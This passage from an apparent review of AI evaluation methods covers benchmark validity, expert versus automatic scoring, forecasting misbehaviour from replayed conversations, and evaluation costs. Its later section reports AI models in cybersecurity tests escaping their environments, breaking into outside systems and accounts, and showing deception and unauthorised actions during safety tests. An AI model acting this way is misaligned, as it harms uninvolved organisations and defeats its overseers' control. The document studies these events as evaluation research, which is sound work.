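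Gevers and Daelemans also tried to predict the results of a model family they had left out of the analysis. They used model size and scores on unrelated tests, then added the commonsense scores. The best predictions with commonsense scores explained 48% of the variance in accuracy on false beliefs and 45% on TRIP. For sarcasm detection and another social task, the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

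Some of the weak correlations may be due to noise. One task had only 31 items, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. But noise can't explain all of them, because a task about what speakers imply had more items than TRIP and still had some negative correlations with the commonsense tests.

The study also included repaired versions of the four tests, with faulty items removed or sentences reworded. Three ranked the models in much the same order as the originals, and none of these was reliably better at predicting performance on the contextual tasks. The fourth, a reworded WinoGrande, changed the ranking, but its correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.35. Fixing a test's errors is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the test more like the situations people want to predict.

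These results concern average scores from a few tests, whereas ADeLe's demand ratings did help to predict individual answers on unfamiliar benchmarks.

### Automatic scoring and expert judgement

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the results of SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests with maintainers' judgements of the same software changes. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

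Maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, an acceptance rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 points lower on average than the scores from the automatic tests (standard error 2.7). Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

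METR's standard error understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap. It leaves out the standard error of the 68%, which is about 7 points because that figure comes from only 47 changes. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points, but that comparison holds AI to a standard that accepted human work often failed to meet.

Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was badly written. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote the tests to check one specific change, as part of a longer discussion between people. The programmers could leave matters such as style to the reviewer. This helps explain why the tests missed these faults.

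METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had only one attempt, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. METR does think the gap makes the slowdown in its trial with experienced developers slightly less surprising.

No automatic test can settle whether open-ended research is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments.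 The graders gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They fixed technical faults and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for practical matters such as a bug in the agent software. Nine of the researchers' 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests, and then presented weak negative results as findings. A high score on a benchmark that tested only engineering could therefore have been a poor guide to the quality of their research.

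AI reviewers partly agreed with the human graders. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it found many of the same flaws. However, it listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, and another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

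Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. Blind review avoids these biases but is inconsistent. Two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not specific to one model. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

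### Forecasting behaviour from old conversations

The clearest way to test predictive power is to make a forecast and later check it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and a grading model checked it for misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After the new model's release, they graded its real conversations in the same way.

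The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

The researchers compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing tests, which use messages that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell in 12 of them, and the existing tests did so in seven, about what chance would give. The existing tests probably did worse because deliberately difficult messages, like red-teamers' attacks, aren't typical of what users write.

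The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast could have a high correlation, because some misbehaviours are much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall. Replaying conversations was more accurate for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. Replaying conversations therefore helps most when behaviour changes, but a developer doesn't know in advance when that will happen.

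The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

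Replayed conversations also look much less like tests. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

The same grading model produces both the forecast and the final result, so any misbehaviour it fails to recognise will be missing from both. Like red teaming, the method can also easily miss rare failures, even when it replays a million conversations.

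Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private conversations. A hospital could do better by running its own recent messages through each new model its supplier offers. This would show how the new model replies, but not what patients do next.

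### When rankings survive

Different evaluation methods sometimes rank systems similarly even when their scores differ. In METR's study, maintainers accepted far fewer changes than passed the automatic tests, but newer Claude models generally did better on both measures. Small differences in test scores were less reliable. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems, about as many as Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but its code was noticeably lower in quality.

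The medical trial tested only three models, too few to show whether the two kinds of test rank models the same way. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions from the full scenario, but it mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations with real people. The differences between the models in those conversations could be due to chance.

Testing the same models in a different way can even reverse their ranking. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a study by Jung and colleagues that gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. Models that scored high on sexism also tended to score high on racism, as the theory behind the questionnaires predicts. But the questionnaire rankings didn't match rankings based on the models' behaviour on related tasks, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite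 directions. Agreement between two questionnaires is therefore weak evidence that either predicts behaviour, and the same caution applies to correlations among benchmarks.

Test settings can change a ranking too. According to MINT Lab, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings. The model could keep its earlier reasoning, and the software condensed old moves instead of deleting them. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in the official test, which is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's original score but lower than its new one. A fair comparison would also give Opus 5 the settings that suit it best.

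### Why two sound studies may not add up

Few studies follow a system from a test score to its effects on people, so buyers often have to combine separate studies. Reynolds argues that combining them can fail even if each study is sound, because one may not measure what the next depends on.

In an invented example, a law firm wants to use AI to draft research memos. One study finds that a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when it has the relevant texts. Another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. These results don't show that the memos will be reliable once lawyers have checked them, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations. If the product overlooks an essential court ruling in 20% of cases, a fifth of the final memos could be seriously flawed even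 though both results are correct.

In a study cited by Reynolds, Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that their suppliers had advertised as free of invented information because they drew on trusted databases. Tools from two major suppliers gave false information in response to more than 17% of queries.

Studies can also fail to add up when they measure the same thing. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* whether its draft has a defect, and *Z* whether the final memo has one. The chance of a defective final memo is

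P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D*, *B*) × P(*D* | *B*)

where the sum covers drafts with and without a defect. A study of drafts can supply the last term. But a study of lawyers' checks usually gives only P(*Z* | *D*), averaged over all systems, and the formula needs a separate figure for systems with each benchmark score.

Suppose a weak system produces 180 defective drafts in 1,000, mostly with invented citations, and lawyers catch 176 of them. A strong system produces 20 in 1,000, but these omit important rulings, and lawyers catch four. Overall, the lawyers catch 180 of 200 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that average to both systems predicts 18 defective memos from the weak system and two from the strong one. The actual numbers are four and 16, so the strong system leads to more defective memos despite producing fewer defective drafts.

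Caban combines the stages more simply, by multiplying their validity. If the tasks, simulated users and scoring preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of what an evaluation is meant to measure, the whole evaluation preserves at most 42%. Caban presents this only as a rule of thumb, and it is a useful warning that losses accumulate. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, and it can't account for unmeasured problems, such as the missing court rulings.

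Reynolds suggests that the firm instead test the whole process on a sample of its own requests and have experts check the final memos. The firm would then not need the benchmark for that decision, but it still wouldn't know whether the benchmark predicts memo quality. To find out, it would have to test several systems and see whether those with higher benchmark scores also produced better memos.

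### How the traditions compare

The table compares how far each tradition's results generalise and what those results have predicted so far. Some methods measure an outcome directly or prove a property, so prediction matters less for them.

| Kind of evaluation | What a result generalises to | What it has been shown to predict | Strength of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Similar items, with the same model and settings | Rankings on similar tests, and results on a few tasks with more context | Good for similar tests, poor for what people achieve with a model |
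| Measures of underlying abilities | Other items with known demands | Success on individual questions, including some from unfamiliar benchmarks | Moderate, from 15 older models and exam-like questions |
| Exploratory experiments | Cases where the same cause is at work | Similar failures in new examples, and sometimes in other models | Good for the models tested, limited for everyday use |
| Red teaming and safety tests | Attacks and situations like those tried | Little about how often misbehaviour occurs after release (7 of 13 directions correct in OpenAI's comparison) | Weak for rates, but one reproduced failure proves that the failure is possible |
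| Replayed conversations | The next reply in conversations like recent ones | The direction of most large changes in misbehaviour | Moderate, from one company's models |
| Preference arenas | Similar voters asking similar questions | Expert preferences, to a fair extent | Moderate for preferences, weak for correctness and safety |
| Randomised trials | Similar people, tasks and versions of the product | Mostly untested, because trials measure the effect directly | Strong for the effect in the trial, uncertain elsewhere |
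| Formal verification | Every input in the stated region | The proven property, if the proof and its assumptions are correct | Very strong inside the region, none outside it |
| Scenario tests and driving records | The stated operating conditions | Mostly untested for scenarios, while driving records measure crashes directly | Strong for injuries where Waymo operates, weak for deaths |

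## What each kind of evaluation costs

The hospital doesn't have the money or time to run a large trial of every chatbot on the market. Someone has to write the test, pay for the computing, and find people with the time and expertise to judge the answers. The hospital may also need the supplier's permission to see conversation records or try an unreleased version, and it has to wait for the result.

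Computing is a trivial part of the cost of evaluating chatbots on a set of written cases. If each case takes 500 tokens and each reply 300, a reply costs 3 cents at the prices that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists for Claude Opus 4.1, an older and expensive model. Running five chatbots on 500 cases would cost $75 at those prices, and less than 50 cents at the prices of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

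The answer key costs far more. ContextQA, which sells testing software, quotes an estimate from *CIO* magazine that human review costs $5 to $50 per item, compared with a fraction of a cent for a language model's judgement. The estimate is rough and ContextQA has a commercial interest in it, but the gap is very large. At those rates, having three doctors judge each of the 500 cases would cost between $7,500 and $75,000.

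The same gap explains why Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rate test items for ADeLe. At less than a cent each, its 289,944 ratings would cost under $2,900, while human ratings at $5 each would cost about $1.4 million. Exploratory experiments usually take mostly researchers' time, though long tasks can also make computing expensive. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 in model costs for each of their two research questions. The cost of red teaming depends mostly on who reads the replies. Trials need participants and months of follow-up, and formal verification needs someone who can write a precise specification.

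### The bills for testing agents

Computing is a much larger expense when evaluating AI agents, because a single task can take many steps. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. One run of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it.

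PaperBench, which requires an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per run. Of this, $8,000 pays for the agent's model and $1,320 for a small language model that grades the work. Grading with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, would cost about $16,600, about twice as much as the agent.

Spending more doesn't reliably give better results. On a test of web browsing, one agent scored 40% at a cost of $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. A buyer wouldn't see this difference on a leaderboard that shows only accuracy.

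These bills mostly cover a single run of each test, which can make an agent look more dependable than it is. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, one agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance, the 25% would have been about 2%, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. Checking for this across the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with eight runs of everything on it, would cost about $320,000.

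### Why costs move in two directions

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. Its earlier estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. At the 13-fold rate, a GAIA result that cost $2,829 would cost about $220 a year later.

However, evaluators mostly want to test the newest models, so they pay the newest models' prices. They also give these models longer tasks, because the older tasks have become too easy. Falling prices help more with the other parts of an evaluation, such as AI graders and simulated patients, where last year's quality may be good enough.

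Good test items may also become more expensive to write. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that only items near the limit of the best models' abilities can distinguish between those models, and that fewer and fewer experts can write such items. It adds that companies will invest too little in good tests, because most of the benefit goes to others. The paper's mathematical model assumes that harder items cost more, so it can't show how fast the cost is rising. The argument is also weaker where a program can generate and check the items, as with the Tower of Hanoi.

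Expert grading of agents is another growing expense. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) tested agents in finance, healthcare and programming over 23,500 turns. At $5 to $50 per turn, expert review would have cost between about $118,000 and $1.2 million. Instead, people wrote the traps, scoring guides and rules in advance, and language models applied them to every run. A program can catch some failures without an expert, for example by checking the log when an agent claims to have updated a record. Rules written in advance are likely to miss failures nobody foresaw. Bousetouane also works for the company behind the testing software.

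### Predicting scores instead of measuring them

Evaluators can save money by running a few benchmarks and predicting the scores on the rest. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Its method, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores.

BenchPress first converts each percentage *s* to log(*s* / (100 − *s*)), which gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts

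score = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

The offsets reflect how good the model is and how easy the benchmark is. The two *u*s describe the model's particular strengths, and the two *v*s describe how much those strengths count towards the benchmark score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that adding more pairs of *u* and *v* made predictions worse. The main pattern in the scores was general capability. The second pattern separated coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics.

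When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. With known scores on five well-chosen benchmarks per model, it was 3.93 points, or 4.55 if all five had to be cheap to run. These last two figures somewhat understate the error, because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same data and counted the known scores as predictions with no error. In a more realistic test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score per model and 4.83 with five, again counting the known scores as predictions with no error.

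When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress's predicted scores put them in the right order 92.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for all pairs with different scores. A hospital could use such predictions to rule out weak chatbots, but not to choose between two that are three points apart.

A predicted score also can't show that a model is unusual. Suppose a developer has accidentally trained a chatbot on the answers to a medical test. BenchPress might predict 70% from the chatbot's other scores, while the chatbot actually gets 90%. The 20-point gap would be a good reason to investigate, but nobody would see it without running the test. If a new chatbot is much worse at children's fevers than older models with similar overall scores, the prediction will be too high in the area where the hospital most needs a warning.

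Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that running a benchmark can reveal where a model fails, whether it has seen the test data and how it handles new kinds of data. Predicting a score instead of measuring it produces no answers for someone such as a nurse to read. If evaluators relied entirely on predictions, they would also stop collecting the scores needed to keep the predictions accurate.

### Asking fewer questions

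Evaluators can instead run every benchmark with fewer items. Item response theory identifies the items that are most informative about a system's ability. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a method called tinyBenchmarks cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. A random sample of 100 questions would typically have a standard error of 4 to 5 points.

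*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to choosing training data. To predict which mixture of data will produce the best large model, developers usually train small models on each mixture, test them, and extrapolate. The researchers used 6,612 saved versions of models, trained on 25 mixtures, and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They estimated the questions' difficulties using models trained on five of the mixtures, then tested models from the other 20 on only 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each question based on the model's earlier answers. They also recorded the probability the model gave to the right answer, which is more informative than whether the model answered correctly.

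On three benchmarks, their method was about as good as the best traditional method at predicting which mixtures would do better, and on four it was better than the alternatives. It failed on the other three, where nearly all the questions were similarly difficult, so there were no especially informative ones to choose.

Truong and colleagues put the reduction in questions at 99.9%, but that figure is based on a total of 50 questions. Using 50 for each of ten benchmarks takes 500 questions, a reduction of 98.7%. The method also needs earlier models' answers to the same questions, so it can't shorten a new test the first time anyone uses it.

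Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten than fixed question sets. Evaluators have cut the computing for fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the most they have achieved is a factor of 2 to 3.5, by using only tasks solved in 30 to 70% of earlier attempts. Each remaining task is still long, and its result varies from run to run.

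Sharing results could save money without shortening the tests. Laboratories, auditors and academics often pay to repeat runs of the same models on the same benchmarks because earlier evaluators published only average scores. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes organising agent evaluations for reuse as the field's main challenge this year.

### Using language models to audit tests

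Language models can also make it cheaper to find faulty items. OpenAI used at least six engineers per problem when it audited SWE-bench Verified. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software settings, and asks it to look for contradictions. In one task, the instructions named one data file but the reference solution used a different one. In another, the instructions required chemical formulas but the scoring program looked for drug names.

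BenchGuard found 12 faults in a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks, and the benchmark's makers confirmed all of them, but this doesn't show how many faults it missed. A test on 50 biology tasks was better for this because experts had independently found 24 problems in them. Five language models together identified 20 of these, and the best single model identified 13. The audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

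The models reported 383 possible faults in those 50 tasks, including duplicates, and people still had to check them. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to sort the 272 that didn't match the experts' list, and found five more clusters of likely faults. So the approach is cheap even with human checking, although people who know the system less well might take longer. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of auditing to 168 benchmarks.

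Writing a whole evaluation seems harder for language models than checking one. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* describes a study in which coding models tried to build tests for agents, and only 30% of the attempts ran successfully. The resulting tests also tended to measure dozens of superficial things instead of whether the agent had done its task.

### When a test harms outsiders

Testing can harm people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models in a cybersecurity test had left their test environment, broken into Hugging Face's systems and entered four accounts on other services. OpenAI stopped using the research prototype involved and imposed stricter controls on its infrastructure, which it said would slow its research.

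Anthropic then found three incidents in its own tests, which affected three more organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model in one incident gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, harmful software from a test ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began its review. It was able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

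In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents had also taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

The evaluator's computing bill doesn't include any of this damage. Better isolation and monitoring reduce the risk, but they cost money and can make a test less realistic. For example, a test without internet access may not show what a model would do with access. Anthropic acknowledges this conflict.

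*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a bill in the US Congress that names the incident and would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. But the bill's duty to report incidents applies only outside structured testing, so a repeat of this incident would not have to be reported.

### How much testing a decision deserves

A test is proportionate if it is useful enough to justify these burdens on the people who run it, pay for it or might be harmed by it. It is useful to a decision-maker only if some possible result would change the decision.

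Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its chatbot is dangerous. A dangerous chatbot would cause $500,000 of harm, and a good one would bring $200,000 of benefit. A test detects 80% of dangerous chatbots but wrongly fails 5% of good ones. On average, it prevents 0.10 × 0.80 × $500,000 = $40,000 of harm and loses 0.90 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $9,000 of benefit. The hospital should be willing to pay up to $31,000 for the test.

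If the chatbot passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2.3%. A second, independent test of the same quality would then be worthless, even if it were free, because its result could not change the hospital's decision. A chatbot that passed the first test and failed the second would still have a 73% chance of being good, and by these figures the hospital should still offer it. A more accurate test, or a test for a different danger, could be worth buying.

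The same reasoning supports stricter tests when a mistake is hard to reverse. The June digest summarises a RAND proposal for testing models whose developers publish the parameters, which lets anyone run and alter them. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. RAND therefore recommends testing these models without the surrounding safeguards and checking whether further training could make them more dangerous. The digest's editors object that the proposal is "proportional" mostly in name, because it lacks a fully developed method for matching the tests to the risk.

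Proportionality is hard to apply to catastrophic risks because it depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. If the harm is large enough, a tiny change in its assumed probability can determine whether almost any test is justified or none is.

### What $10,000 buys

The table shows what $10,000 could buy the hospital from each kind of evaluation. It uses the prices above, including $5 to $50 for an expert judgement and up to a cent for an AI one. The $50 per trial participant is an assumption, and a real trial could easily cost more. The graphics processor rate of $2.50 per hour comes from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, which uses it for Nvidia's H100.

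| Kind of evaluation | What $10,000 buys | Largest part of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of written cases | 200 to 2,000 expert judgements for the answer key | Expertise |
| Agent benchmark | One run of PaperBench, or three of GAIA at the highest price | Computing |
| Measures of underlying abilities | At least a million AI ratings of test items | Building the scales and collecting answers from many models |
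| Exploratory experiments | 200 to 2,000 messages checked by an expert | Researchers' time |
| Red teaming | 250,000 automated attempts, or 200 to 2,000 replies read by an expert | Expertise |
| Randomised trial | 200 participants | Participants, follow-up and delay |
| Formal verification | 4,000 hours on a graphics processor | Writing the specification |
| Test driving | Less than a hundredth of a cent for each of the 275 million miles needed | Distance and delay |

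The numbers in the table differ in usefulness. If none of the 250,000 automated attacks succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.001%, but only if the attempts were independent and the AI judge detected every failure. If experts read 200 to 2,000 replies and found no failures, the limit would be between 1.5% and 0.15%, but the hospital could trust the judgements more. The 4,000 hours of computing would be enough for many proofs about a small classifier, but none about the safety of the chatbot's advice.

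With 100 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is nearly 6 percentage points, so the trial would probably miss a 4-point improvement. The hospital would do better to spend its $10,000 on expert review of the chatbot's replies to its own patients' messages and to some messages written to make the chatbot fail. If ten hospitals contributed $10,000 each, they could fund a trial with 2,000 patients at the same assumed price per patient, which would reduce the standard error to about 1.9 points.
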